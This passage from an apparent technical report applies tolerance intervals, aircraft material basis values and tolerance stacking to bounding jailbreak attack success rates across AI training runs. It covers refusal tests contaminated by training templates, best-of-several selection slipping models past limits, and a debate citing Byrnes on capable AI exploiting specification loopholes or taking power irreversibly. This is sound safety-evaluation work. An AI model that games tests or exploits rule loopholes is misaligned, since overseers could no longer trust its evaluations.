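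Moving to statistics did not necessarily leave reactors further from their limits. *Rank statistics and bootstrap*, from a French nuclear safety institute, reports that realistic calculations free up a significant margin and that the industry uses them to justify higher power and longer fuel cycles. AI developers could likewise use a more precise test to release models closer to the limit.

### Using the mean and standard deviation

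A test that only counts passes treats a run at 19% the same as a run at 8%. If the results follow a bell curve, the developer can use their actual values and needs far fewer runs. The recipe passes if

$$\bar{x} + k s \le L$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the observed runs and $s$ their standard deviation. The tolerance factor $k$ depends on the number of runs, the coverage and the confidence. With the true mean and standard deviation, $k$ for 95% coverage would be 1.645. With estimates from $n$ runs, $k$ has to be larger to allow for errors in both:

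$$k = \frac{t'_{n-1,\,C}\left(z_p\sqrt{n}\right)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

A share $p$ of a bell curve lies below the point $z_p$ standard deviations above its mean, so $z_{0.95} = 1.645$. The numerator is the value that a variable with a noncentral t distribution falls below with probability $C$. That distribution has $n - 1$ degrees of freedom and the noncentrality in brackets. In practice, people look up $k$ in published tables of one-sided tolerance factors. The next table gives $k$ for 95% coverage and 95% confidence and applies it to the invented example, assuming that every sample has a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

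| Number of runs | $k$ | Upper limit, $10 + 2k$ | Result against a limit of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.66 | 25.3% | Fail |
| 4 | 5.14 | 20.3% | Fail |
| 5 | 4.20 | 18.4% | Pass |
| 10 | 2.91 | 15.8% | Pass |
| 30 | 2.22 | 14.4% | Pass |
| Unlimited | 1.645 | 13.3% | Pass |

Three runs fail and ten pass with the same mean and standard deviation, because three runs give a very poor estimate of the spread. The standard deviation of three runs is less than half the true value 22% of the time, compared with about 1% for ten runs. The large $k$ for three runs allows for the possibility that a small spread is due to luck.

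A developer could easily miss this by calculating the wrong interval. NCSS's *Tolerance Intervals for Normal Data*, a software manual, explains that a confidence interval usually concerns a parameter such as the mean, while a tolerance interval concerns a proportion of the distribution. With three runs in the invented example, the 95% confidence interval for the mean is about 5% to 15%. This interval estimates the recipe's average and does not show how many runs exceed the 20% limit, but a developer might take it as a pass because the whole interval is below 20%.

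Five runs can replace 59 only if the results follow a bell curve. The method fails badly when results have two peaks, as some did in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues. In the earlier invented case, nine runs in ten have an attack success rate near 5% and one in ten has a rate of 55%. A sample of ten runs will contain only good runs 35% of the time. When it does, and the good runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the calculated upper limit is about 5 + 2.91 × 1, or 7.9%. The recipe then passes easily, although 10% of the runs it produces are far above 20%. The test is supposed to pass such a recipe at most 5% of the time.

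If one of the ten runs is bad, the standard deviation rises to about 16 points, the upper limit rises to about 56%, and the recipe fails. But the formula does not protect the developer when all ten runs are good. Checking the results for a bell curve does not help in that case, because ten good runs show no sign of the second peak. The 59-run test makes no assumption about the distribution's shape and would pass this recipe only 0.2% of the time.

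Attack success rates near zero raise a milder problem, because they cannot fall below zero and often have a longer tail on the high side. Analysts can sometimes fix this by transforming the rates before calculating the limit, but no simple transformation turns two separate clusters into one bell curve.

### Batches of aircraft material

Aircraft engineers use the same formula with the sign reversed, because weak material is the danger. They calculate the mean minus $k$ standard deviations to find a strength that nearly all of the material will exceed. With 95% confidence, at least 99% of the material is stronger than the A-basis value, and at least 90% is stronger than the B-basis value.

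*§ 25.613 Material strength properties and material design values*, in the online US code of federal regulations (eCFR), sets the requirement for large aircraft. Designers must use the 99% level where a single member carries the load and its failure would destroy the component's integrity. They may use the 90% level for redundant structures, in which other members can safely take over the load.

Both values depend on a realistic estimate of the spread. *Toray 3960 T1100GC 24K 71E Unidirectional Prepreg* (Chavez-Salas and Castillo, 2025), a statistical report on a carbon-fibre material, explains why early tests tend to underestimate the spread. A manufacturer usually makes all the material for these tests within two or three weeks, and several nominally separate batches may contain ingredients from the same production batch. Over years of production, the ingredients and conditions vary more.

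Engineers deal with this partly by requiring several batches. *MIL-HDBK-17-1F*, a US military handbook on composite materials, treats the number of batches and the number of specimens per batch as separate quantities. Before pooling the data, analysts also test whether the batches differ. Chavez-Salas and Castillo reserve the term "basis value" for results that meet all the requirements of the current industry handbook, and call results from one or two batches "estimates".

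Analysts can also raise the measured spread. Experience suggests that the standard deviation of a composite's strength is at least 6% of its mean. If the measured figure is below 4%, analysts replace it with 6%. If it is between 4% and 8%, they halve it and add 4 percentage points, and if it is above 8%, they leave it alone. Suppose 18 specimens have a mean strength of 100 units and a standard deviation of 3, and pooling is allowed. The B-basis factor for 18 specimens is 1.97, so the B-basis value would be 100 − 1.97 × 3 = 94.1. With the adjusted standard deviation of 6, it falls to 88.2. Chavez-Salas and Castillo describe the adjustment as temporary, until the manufacturer has made and tested about 8 to 15 production batches.

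In AI training, a pretraining run is like a batch, and the post-training runs on its base model are like specimens cut from that batch. Like batches made close together, runs that a developer completes within one month, on one cluster and with one software version, may vary less than the following year's runs. The 6% minimum comes from long experience with composites and has no counterpart in AI. Developers can still widen the measured spread when all the runs were made close together, but they would need data on later runs to know by how much.

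### Three seeds of a Turkish model

*ufakzeka-1* (Teke, 2026) gives a real example of how little three runs can show. It describes a Turkish chat model with 151 million parameters, which Teke built from scratch for about $286. One acceptance test checked whether the model still remembered the user's name after a long story, without confusing it with a character's name. This tests reliability rather than safety, but it has the same form as a refusal test. Models trained from three seeds, using the released recipe and identical data, failed 3, 9 and 18 of 50 trials.

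The three models had failure rates of 6%, 18% and 36%, with a mean of 20%. With 50 trials per model, chance would produce a standard error of about 5.7 points around that mean. The observed rates have a standard deviation of 15 points. If the models were equally reliable, a spread this wide would occur less than once in a thousand times. Most of the spread therefore reflects real differences between the models.

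With a limit of 20% on this test, two seeds would have passed and one would have failed by a wide margin. The tolerance formula gives an upper limit of 20 + 7.66 × 15.1, or about 136%. A rate can't exceed 100%, so these three runs support no claim about 95% of runs.

Teke later enlarged the test to 200 trials. Three seeds of the next recipe then failed 23%, 15% and 29.5% of the trials, so the spread was not just a product of the small test. Their helpfulness scores ranged from 75.2 to 81.2, almost as wide as the range of 75 to 82 across the last fourteen checkpoints, which came from many different recipes. Teke could have learned almost nothing about which recipe was better from a single run of each, and the project switched to three seeds per recipe. Going by the tables above, three seeds are enough to reveal a large spread but far too few to set a limit on it.

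Larger models might vary less than one this small. Teke's figures are still useful because developers rarely publish results from several seeds on their own acceptance tests.

### Choosing the best of several runs

A developer with three checkpoints like Teke's would naturally release the one with the best score. This is often sensible, although the best score will be partly luck, and more so when the test is less precise.

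In the invented example, suppose that a developer trains ten checkpoints whose true attack success rates have a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 2 points, then selects the one with the lowest measured rate. If the developer tests each checkpoint with 1,000 answers, the selected checkpoint will have a measured rate of about 6.6% and a true rate of about 7.2% on average, so most of the apparent improvement is real. With only 100 answers per checkpoint, the selected checkpoint will on average have a lower measured rate, about 4.5%, but a higher true rate, about 8.3%.

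Selection can also get an unacceptable model past a limit. Suppose all ten checkpoints have a true rate of 22% and the limit is 20%. Each one has about a 7% chance of passing a test with 1,000 answers, so the chance that at least one passes is about 50%.

Banerjee and colleagues cite a study of ordinary language tasks in which Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT with many seeds and improved validation performance by 7% over earlier published results. A reader who saw only the best score might credit the method with an improvement that came from making many attempts.

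A second test on fresh prompts corrects the score only if the developer uses it once. If the checkpoint fails and the developer moves on to the next best, the fresh test has become part of the selection. The prompts also have to be new to the model. Teke's early test of whether the model refused requests about chemical, biological and incendiary agents used the same request template that had produced the safety training data, and the model passed all 64 trials. When Teke reworded the requests so that they appeared nowhere in the training data, the same model passed only 34. Teke then trained on many more phrasings while keeping the test's templates out of the data, and the released model passed all 64 trials with unseen wording.

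A fresh test of the selected checkpoint does not provide evidence about the recipe. If nine of ten runs failed and the tenth passed a careful second test, the tenth may be fit for release, but a process criterion has to count the nine failures. The developer could legitimately redefine the recipe as training ten runs and keeping the best, but each trial would then take ten training runs, so a 59-trial test would take 590.

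The aircraft rule in eCFR similarly allows designers to assume higher strengths if they make a "premium selection", which means testing a specimen of each individual item before use. The designer then relies on a check of every piece instead of a claim about the material in general. AI developers are better placed to do this in one respect, because they can test the exact checkpoint they will deploy without damaging it, but they can select only for properties they can measure.

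### Severity and cost

The coverage a developer needs depends on what happens when a run exceeds the limit. The aircraft rule requires 99% where the failure of one part would make the structure fail, and 90% where other parts can take the load. The distribution-free test requires 299 runs for 99% coverage and 29 for 90%. A comparable rule for AI could require 99% coverage where refusal training is the only barrier to a serious harm, and 90% where separate filters and monitoring would catch most of what the model lets through. The lower figure makes sense only if those safeguards still work when the model fails.

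It also matters whether the developer would notice a bad run. If the developer reliably tests every checkpoint before release, a bad run wastes computing time but harms nobody. With 90% coverage, the developer would need about 1.1 runs on average for each acceptable checkpoint, which may take fewer resources than improving the recipe. If tests on the finished checkpoint would miss the failure, coverage is the main protection.

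The worst harms call for more coverage than anyone can demonstrate by repeating runs. When all $n$ runs pass, the share of bad runs that the test cannot rule out is roughly $3/n$. To show at 95% confidence that at most one run in a thousand exceeds a limit, a developer would need 2,995 clean runs. Teke's pretraining cost about $66, so 59 repeats would cost about $3,900. For a seven-billion-parameter model that takes 15,000 GPU-hours per run, 59 repeats would take 885,000 GPU-hours. For a very large model, the developer may be able to afford only one run, which supports a claim of 5% coverage.

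A worst-case limit avoids this arithmetic but needs a bound that holds whatever the weights are. For the most severe harms, restricting what any model can do, for example by withholding access to a dangerous tool, is often more realistic than estimating how rarely a bad model appears. However, the restriction also applies to good runs and removes legitimate uses along with dangerous ones. That is hard to justify for a moderate harm, such as a slightly higher rate of rude answers, for which a statistical limit with 90% coverage would be enough.

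The two rules can also be combined. Mendizábal Sanz explains that even in realistic calculations of a reactor accident, US rules require analysts to examine the whole plausible range of pipe break sizes and locations, while they use probabilities for most other inputs. An AI developer could similarly treat the seed as random and require the recipe to pass separately for each plausible type of attack. Attackers do not pick a method at random, so an average over methods would understate the risk from those who find the one that works best.

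## Tolerance stacking: combining variation from several stages and components

Repeating a whole recipe tests it as a single step. Engineers often have to judge a machine's design before it is built, so they use tolerance stacking: they estimate how much each part will vary and calculate the combined effect on the finished product. This method could suit AI developers because the stages of training differ so much in cost. A developer who can afford only a few pretraining runs can still repeat post-training many times, study each stage separately and then combine the results.

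### From a shaft to a general rule

Chase, in *Minimum-Cost Tolerance Allocation*, gives the example of a shaft that runs in two bearings inside a housing. The shaft needs free space at its end, and the design calls for a gap of 20 thousandths of an inch, plus or minus 15. Seven dimensions determine this gap, including the widths of the two bearings and the thickness of a retaining ring. Each has a tolerance, the deviation from the nominal value that the designer permits or expects. The seven tolerances are 1.5, 8, 2.5, 2, 6, 2 and 2.5 thousandths.

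If every dimension is off by its full tolerance in the direction that narrows the gap, the errors add up to 24.5 thousandths. That is more than the whole gap, so the parts would not fit. But seven unrelated errors will almost never all narrow the gap by their full tolerance, since some usually widen it. To allow for this, engineers take the square root of the sum of the squared tolerances, which here gives 11.1 thousandths. That is less than the gap, so the parts pass this calculation.

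In the shaft example, an error of one thousandth in any dimension changes the gap by one thousandth. Other products respond more strongly to some parts than to others. Let the final property be $Y = f(x_1, \dots, x_n)$, where each $x_i$ is a contributor. For small deviations from the nominal values,

$$\Delta Y \approx a_1 \Delta x_1 + \dots + a_n \Delta x_n, \qquad a_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

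The sensitivity $a_i$ is the change in the final property per unit of change in contributor $i$. If contributor $i$ has tolerance $t_i$, the two stacking rules are

$$T_{\text{worst}} = \sum_i |a_i|\, t_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad T_{\text{RSS}} = \sqrt{\sum_i (a_i t_i)^2}$$

where RSS stands for root sum square.

A lawn mower starter clutch shows why sensitivities matter. Its rollers wedge between a hub and a ring, and the contact angle must stay within one degree of its nominal 7 degrees. Chase gives the ring's diameter twice the tolerance of the roller's radius. But the angle is about four times as sensitive to the roller's radius as to the ring's diameter, so the roller contributes 0.24 degrees of variation and the ring only 0.12. The hub contributes 0.61 degrees. The worst-case sum is 0.97 degrees, and the RSS value is 0.66.

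The worst-case sum needs few assumptions. If every part is within its tolerance and the sum is within the limit, every assembly will fit, whatever the source of the errors and whether or not they are related. But someone has to check every part, and a product with many parts needs very precise parts. With $n$ equal contributors, the worst-case sum grows as $n$, while the RSS value grows only as $\sqrt{n}$, so for four contributors RSS is half the worst case.

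Scholz (1995) explains the assumptions behind RSS in *Tolerance Stack Analysis Methods*, a review for the aircraft maker Boeing. Each contributor must vary randomly around its nominal value, with a tolerance equal to three standard deviations. The final property must follow a bell curve, either because every contributor does or because there are many contributors and none dominates. The errors must also be independent, which Scholz considers the most essential assumption because it allows them to cancel. Thermal expansion, for example, violates independence because heat tends to enlarge several parts together, and the formula then needs extra terms for the covariance between contributors. If all the assumptions hold, 99.73% of assemblies will be within the RSS tolerance.

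### Four contributors to an attack success rate

In the invented example, the mean attack success rate is 10% and the limit is 20%. Suppose four contributors can move the measured rate away from the mean: the pretraining run, the post-training run, compression (storing the finished weights at lower precision so that the model runs on less hardware), and measurement error. The tolerances below, also invented, are in percentage points of attack success rate, so every sensitivity is 1.

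| Contributor | Tolerance | Standard deviation | Tolerance squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 6 | 2.00 | 36 |
| Post-training run | 4 | 1.33 | 16 |
| Compression of the weights | 2 | 0.67 | 4 |
| Measurement | 2 | 0.67 | 4 |
| Total | 14 | | 60 |

The worst-case sum gives 10 + 14 = 24%, which fails the limit. RSS gives 10 + √60, or about 17.7%, which passes.

Reducing a tolerance by one point helps most where its square is largest. Pretraining accounts for 36 of the 60, so reducing its tolerance from 6 to 5 points would lower the RSS result by about 0.75 points. Reducing the measurement tolerance from 2 to 1 would lower it by only about 0.2.

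Unlike the other contributors, measurement does not change the model. It belongs in the stack if the developer will compare a measured rate with the limit. A standard deviation of 0.67 points corresponds to a test with about 2,000 answers. The developer also has to remove measurement error from the estimates for the other stages to avoid counting it twice.

If measured rates follow a bell curve, only 0.135% of them would exceed the RSS result of 17.7%, and about one in 19,000 would exceed 20%. These figures are less exact than they look. Scholz warns that where the bell curve gives a 99.73% probability of falling within two-sided limits, the real probability may be only 98%. Here there are only four contributors, and pretraining supplies 60% of the variance, so the result depends heavily on the shape of the pretraining spread. If pretraining produced two clusters of models, the sum would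 have two clusters as well.

The calculation also treats the tolerances as known, so it gives a coverage without a confidence level. Suppose the developer estimated the pretraining standard deviation of 2 points from ten runs. At 95% confidence, the true value could be as high as 3.3 points, which makes the tolerance 9.9 instead of 6. RSS then gives 21.0%, and the recipe fails. With three runs, the true standard deviation could be more than four times the estimate. Stacking lets the developer repeat the cheap stages many times, but the developer still needs enough pretraining runs.

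### Optimistic tolerances and shifted means

Manufacturers found that more assemblies failed than RSS predicted. In 1962, A. Bender proposed multiplying the RSS value by 1.5. Scholz traces this factor to the observation that production operators, when asked what tolerance they can hold, usually name about two thirds of the true spread. Dividing by two thirds corrects for this. Other factors depend on the shape of the distribution. For example, the factor is 1.73 if a part is equally likely to have any size within its tolerance.

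A developer who estimates tolerances from a few runs on one cluster could be too optimistic for similar reasons. But the figure of 1.5 comes from the habits of machine operators, and nothing suggests that it is right for training.

Inflating the spread is also an indirect way to handle a different problem, an average that is off target. A worn tool can make every part slightly too large. Some factories aim off target on purpose, because they can rework an oversized part but have to scrap an undersized one. If a factory makes its bolts slightly thick and its holes slightly narrow for this reason, both shifts reduce the clearance in every assembly, so their effects add up rather than partly canceling as random errors do. Scholz reports that Greenwood and Chase compared using a general inflation factor for this purpose to a Band-Aid, since it does not address the shift itself.

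*Information Models for Design Tolerancing* (Sudarsan, Roy and colleagues, 2000) describes how Motorola's Six Sigma quality programme allowed for a process mean drifting up to 1.5 standard deviations from its target. If the mean drifts that far towards a limit set six standard deviations from the target, it is still 4.5 standard deviations from the limit, which corresponds to 3.4 defects per million. Motorola's engineers could represent a drifting mean by a larger standard deviation, or a sustained shift by a correction to the nominal values.

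Suppose that in the example something common to all runs, such as a change of data supplier, raises the rate by 3 points. Adding this to plain RSS gives 10 + 3 + 7.7, or about 20.7%, and the recipe fails. Greenwood and Chase, building on earlier work by Mansoor, used a different formula:

$$T = \eta \sum_i |a_i|\, t_i + (1 - \eta)\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i t_i)^2}$$

Here $\eta$ is the largest shift as a share of each tolerance. The formula gives plain RSS when $\eta$ is 0 and the worst-case sum when $\eta$ is 1. A total shift of 3 points out of 14 gives $\eta$ = 0.214 and a result of 19.1%, which passes.

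| Rule | Calculation | Result | Against a limit of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sum | 10 + 14 | 24.0% | Fail |
| RSS | 10 + 7.746 | 17.7% | Pass |
| RSS inflated by 1.5 | 10 + 1.5 × 7.746 | 21.6% | Fail |
| RSS plus a shift of 3 points | 10 + 3 + 7.746 | 20.7% | Fail |
| Greenwood and Chase, same shift | 10 + 3 + 0.786 × 7.746 | 19.1% | Pass |

The last two rows differ because Greenwood and Chase assumed that the tolerance covers both the shift and the spread, so a part with a larger shift must have a smaller spread. A factory can enforce this by rejecting parts outside the tolerance. But if a developer has measured the spread of some runs around their own average, a later shift would add to the full spread, and 20.7% is the right result.

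A developer has to choose the rule before calculating the results, because calculating all five and reporting a favourable one doesn't test anything. Plain RSS requires evidence that no stage shifts the mean, and some stages clearly do. In Fraser and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning made models more harmful whatever the seed. An automatic judge can also shift the measured rate of every model at once, as it did by 25 points in Chang and colleagues' tests, and collecting more answers would not reduce that error.

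### Working back from the limit

Designers often use the stacking rules in reverse, starting from the limit on the finished product and calculating how much each part may vary. In the example, the mean is 10 points from the limit, and the developer has to divide those 10 points among the stages.

Chase describes a simple method called proportional scaling. The designer leaves fixed any tolerance that cannot change, such as that of a part from an outside supplier, and multiplies the others by one common factor. A developer may have to treat pretraining in this way, because spending more on a pretraining run does not obviously make the next one more similar to it. With pretraining fixed at 6 points and a shift of 3 points, the RSS value of all four tolerances may be at most 7. The factor for the other three stages is therefore

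$$P = \sqrt{\frac{7^2 - 6^2}{4^2 + 2^2 + 2^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{13}{24}} \approx 0.74$$

The next table gives the allowances, in percentage points, that would just meet the limit under each rule.

| Rule | Pretraining (fixed) | Post-training | Compression | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sum | 6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| RSS inflated by 1.5 | 6 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| RSS plus a shift of 3 points | 6 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
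| RSS | 6 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The developer can reduce the measurement tolerance from 2 to 1.5 points by using about 3,700 answers instead of 2,000. A less aggressive setting might reduce the compression tolerance enough. For post-training, the developer could reject runs whose attack success rate is too far above the average for their base model. Another option is to keep all the tolerances and improve the safety training until the mean attack success rate falls from 10% to about 9.2%, although the model may then also refuse more harmless requests.

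Which of these is best depends on cost. In the shaft example, the original tolerances cost $9.34 per assembly. When Chase searched for the cheapest tolerances that would meet the limit in the worst case, the cost rose to $11.07. Under RSS, some tolerances could be looser and the cost fell to $8.06, with 0.27% of assemblies outside the limit. The search requires a curve for each part that relates its cost to its tolerance. Chase notes that few people have checked the form of these curves and that the example uses decades-old data. Developers know the curve for measurement, since halving the error takes four times as many answers. They would have to estimate the curves for the other stages.

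If a product has several requirements, each part that affects more than one of them has to meet the strictest of the resulting allowances. The same is true of training, where one post-training run affects the attack success rate, the rate of wrong refusals and many other properties. A developer would therefore calculate an allowance for each property and then check whether one way of running the stage can meet them all.

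### When effects do not add up

Sudarsan and colleagues warn that RSS can lead to serious errors when the final property is a strongly curved function of its contributors. The usual alternative is Monte Carlo simulation. The developer gives each contributor a probability distribution, draws one random value from each, and calculates the final property. After many repetitions, the share of results above the limit estimates the share of models that would exceed it. Sudarsan and colleagues explain that the estimate's precision improves with the square root of the number of repetitions. In a stack like this one, each repetition is a line of arithmetic, so 10,000 of them take almost no computing time.

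As another invented example, suppose that compression is usually harmless but adds 10 points to any checkpoint whose attack success rate was already above 14%. Before compression, the rates have a standard deviation of √(2² + 1.33²), or 2.4 points, so 14% is 1.66 standard deviations above the mean and about 4.8% of checkpoints exceed it. In a simulation with 10,000 repetitions, roughly 480 would end up near 24% or higher.

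RSS would still give 17.7%, because it uses the sensitivities at the mean, where compression behaves normally. It predicts that one in 19,000 results would exceed the limit, but the true figure is about one in 21. This recipe would narrowly satisfy a requirement that 95% of models meet the limit, but not a 99% requirement.

The simulation reveals the problem only if the developer has included the threshold at 14%. To learn about that threshold, the developer must have compressed at least one checkpoint above it. If the developer compressed ten randomly chosen checkpoints, there is a 61% chance that none of them was above 14%. The simulation would then repeat the RSS formula's mistake, but its result would look more precise.

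### Do the stages of training stack?

In mechanical design, the sensitivities come from geometry. *Tolerance Analysis of 2-D and 3-D Assemblies* (Chase, 1999) shows this for a cylinder that a block holds in position inside a frame, where the critical property is the gap between the cylinder and the frame above it. The engineer draws closed chains of dimensions through the points of contact. Because the chains must stay closed when any one dimension changes, the equations determine how far the parts move. A single matrix calculation then gives all the sensitivities before anyone has made a part.

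Developers have no equations of this kind relating a seed to an attack success rate. The sensitivities in the four-contributor example are all 1 only because each tolerance is already expressed as an effect on the final rate. Such a stack combines effects the developer has measured, but it cannot predict a new one. For example, a developer who knows how much post-training runs differ in their response to jailbreaks cannot infer from that how much they differ in leaking private data.

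Stacking is still possible, because Sudarsan and colleagues allow the function that links the parts to the product to come from experiments, with numerical estimates of the sensitivities. A developer could estimate the effect of compression by testing several checkpoints before and after it on the same prompts. If five checkpoints changed by +1, +2, +2, +3 and +2 points, the average change of 2 points would be a shift, and the standard deviation of 0.7 points would give a tolerance of about 2.1 points. If the developer recorded only "compression: 2 points", the record would not show that the change was a shift. Adding both the shift and the tolerance to the example raises the RSS result from 17.7% to 19.8%.

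Later fine-tuning would add another stage of variation, and Fraser and colleagues' results suggest that it could be large. In their most extreme case, the gap between seeds was 9 points. If the five seeds are treated as draws from a bell curve, that gap implies a standard deviation of about 3.9 and a tolerance of nearly 12, more than the 10 points available in the example. The typical figure could be much smaller, especially for a safer model. But a developer who lets customers fine-tune a model cannot assume that the original tolerance stack still applies.

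The effects of the stages may also depend on one another. If compression adds 1 point to checkpoints from one base model and 5 points to checkpoints from another, compression has no single tolerance. The developer can check for this dependence by compressing checkpoints from several base models and comparing the changes. Similarly, the spread between post-training runs may be wider on some base models than on others, but RSS uses one figure for all of them.

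Even a carefully measured sensitivity holds only near the conditions in which the developer measured it. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment with multiple-choice questions, the runs split into two clusters when questions made up 10% of the training data, but not when the share exceeded 20%. A developer who varied the share only between 25% and 35% would probably have concluded that it hardly affects whether a run learns the answer format.

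The stacking formulas assume that the final property changes smoothly, but Scholz points out that this can fail even in simple mechanical cases, such as the distance between a drilled hole and its intended position. If the hole is exactly in place, moving it in any direction increases the distance, so opposite errors don't cancel and no single sensitivity can describe their effect. Similarly, a deviation can raise an attack success rate that is close to zero but can hardly lower it.

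A related assumption appears in the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), which concerns machine-learned parts of systems such as vehicles. The data specify what such a part should do but can never include every possible input, so safety depends on the part responding smoothly to inputs that lie between the training examples. Formal proof methods do not scale to large neural networks, so engineers have to rely on testing. For a stack, the developer should therefore test complete models as well as separate stages.

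### Achiam and Byrnes on engineering practice

Researchers disagree about how much AI safety can borrow from this kind of engineering. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote on Twitter in 2021 that adopting the safety practices of other engineering professions would be enough, and called rejecting them wholesale "one of the dumbest mistakes" by otherwise very smart people. In 2022, he called for a written specification, which he imagined running to hundreds of pages, that would set out specific behaviours and "acceptable error tolerances" for various areas of application.

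Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that could do what the most capable people do, such as founding and running a company. Byrnes had worked as a physicist at an engineering firm, where his colleagues built missile guidance systems and an instrument for a probe that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what their device had to do and in what conditions. They also used models to predict the performance of the whole device from the tolerances of its components, and compared those predictions with large amounts of test data.

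Byrnes argues that none of this is available for AGI. A bridge designer can specify how far a bridge may sway under a given load, but nobody could have given Jeff Bezos a specification in 1994 for the cloud computing business that Amazon later invented. An AGI in the same role would be valuable precisely because it did things no one had foreseen. Byrnes still thinks an AGI that gained the chance to take power irreversibly would have to behave well the first time, so something like the engineering standard is the minimum, though nobody yet knows how to meet it.

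Byrnes argues that a specification can't just list what a system must not do, such as breaking the law, because a capable system would find loopholes in the letter of any list, however long. If the system could be trusted to follow the spirit of the rules, "don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages. This argument is strong for systems that search for loopholes, but weaker against Achiam's proposal as a guide for testing, because a tester must decide which behaviours count as bad and how often they may occur before judging whether a system passes.

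Readers of the post raised further objections. One pointed out that AI companies already write long specifications for how their chatbots should handle requests for weapons or medical advice, and that these grow as the models improve. Another argued for much narrower goals, such as making a single response from a language model resist certain kinds of hacking 99.99% of the time. This reader noted that vehicle engineers make cars safer without solving every problem that cars cause for society.

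A goal of this kind can at least be measured. To show 99.99% reliability at 95% confidence, a tester would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure, which is realistic for single responses from a finished checkpoint. Byrnes accepts that language models could reach such a figure for a specific task in a specific situation, but compares this to a car tested only on a warm, dry indoor track at less than 10 kilometres per hour, which might fail as soon as someone drives it fast in cold rain. Byrnes says that no language model resists all jailbreaks, and concludes that reliability under test conditions does not carry over to unusual conditions.

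The disagreement therefore depends largely on how closely test conditions resemble actual use. A developer can set a limit on the attack success rate for stated prompts, and check it, without a theory of how training works. Achiam's error tolerances are workable in that sense. Dividing the limit among the stages works only if their effects add up roughly as the developer assumes, which experiments would need to test. To claim that the limit will hold for new kinds of attack or a much more capable successor, the developer would need the sort of understanding that Byrnes describes.

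Byrnes's account also suggests a better use for a stack than a simple pass or fail. Engineers in these projects compare each test result with their model's prediction, because a mismatch can reveal something the model left out. The four-contributor stack predicts that complete runs will have measured rates around 10%, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. If the rates are normally distributed, about one run in 4,000 would have a rate of 19% or more. If one of the first three runs came out at 19%, it would still meet the limit, but the developer would have good reason to think the stack was wrong.

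Some other suggestions concern the system around the model. One reader proposed a switch, physically separate from any network, that cuts power to the data centre. Engineers can analyse such a switch with ordinary methods because it is much simpler than the model, although someone still has to recognise when to use it. Another reader suggested building a reliable system from many unreliable AI copies, with some catching the errors of others. But copies of one checkpoint have identical weights, so a prompt that gets past one is likely to get past the rest.

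## When sources of variation are dependent

Copies of one checkpoint are an extreme case of dependence. Two training stages, training runs or safeguards usually have only some things in common, so they fail together more often than they would if they were independent, but not always. A developer who treats them as independent will usually set the RSS tolerance too low, count the same evidence several times and overestimate how much a second safeguard adds.

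### Stages that vary together

RSS relies on errors partly cancelling. Suppose a developer uses one automatic filter to remove harmful text from both the pretraining and post-training data, and updates it from time to time. When a version misses more than usual, both stages will tend to make the model worse than average, so their errors add up. The filter is a common cause, a single source of error that affects several stages, runs or tests at once.

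If two effects have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance of their sum is $\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2$. The last term is twice the covariance. Each tolerance is three standard deviations, so the stacking rule becomes

$$T = \sqrt{\sum_i (a_i t_i)^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} \rho_{ij}\, a_i a_j\, t_i t_j}$$

In the invented example, the mean attack success rate is 10%, the limit is 20%, and the squared tolerances of the four contributors add up to 60. The tolerances are 6 points for pretraining and 4 points for post-training, so a correlation of $\rho$ between them adds 2 × 6 × 4 × $\rho$, or $48\rho$, to that sum.

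| Correlation between pretraining and post-training | Sum under the root | Result | Against a limit of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 36 | 16.0% | Pass |
| 0 | 60 | 17.7% | Pass |
| 0.5 | 84 | 19.2% | Pass |
| 1 | 108 | 20.4% | Fail |

The recipe fails once the correlation exceeds 0.83. A negative correlation would help, and a developer could create one by giving more safety training to base models that turn out worse.

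A developer who doesn't know the correlation can assume it is 1. The two tolerances are then added, and their total of 10 points is combined with the other two contributors by RSS. Assuming a correlation of 1 among all four contributors gives the worst-case sum of 24%.

Studying each stage separately shows how much its effect varies but not how the two effects are correlated, so the developer has to measure both in the same complete runs. A few runs give only an imprecise estimate of the correlation. If the observed correlation in five runs is zero, the 95% confidence interval still reaches 0.88. A correlation that high would give 20.1%, and the recipe would fail. If the observed correlation is zero in ten runs, the interval reaches 0.63, and the recipe passes at 19.5%.

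### Runs that share a base model

Suppose a developer has $n$ models, with $m$ post-training runs on each base model. The average over all of them includes $n$ separate post-training effects but only $n/m$ separate pretraining effects, so its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{X}) = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n/m} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{n} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

Here $\sigma^2 = \sigma_B^2 + \sigma_W^2$ is the total variance, and $\rho = \sigma_B^2/\sigma^2$ is the share that comes from the base model. It is also the correlation between two models built on the same base. With independent runs the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$, so the effective number of runs is

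$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Chang and colleagues measured a 32 to 19 split between base model and post-training for jailbreak success rates, which gives a $\rho$ of about 0.63. Sixty models built on three base models, 20 on each, therefore give about as precise an estimate of the recipe's mean as 60 / (1 + 19 × 0.63), or 4.6, independent runs. More post-training runs on the same three base models could raise this to at most 3 / 0.63, or 4.8.

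The measured split is uncertain, and taking opposite ends of the two confidence intervals gives anything from 3.5 to 9 effective runs. The number also depends on the property. For which jailbreaks work, the correlation between runs is 0.984 with a shared base model and 0.811 without one. This implies that the base model accounts for about 92% of the difference between runs, so sixty models count as 3.3 effective runs.

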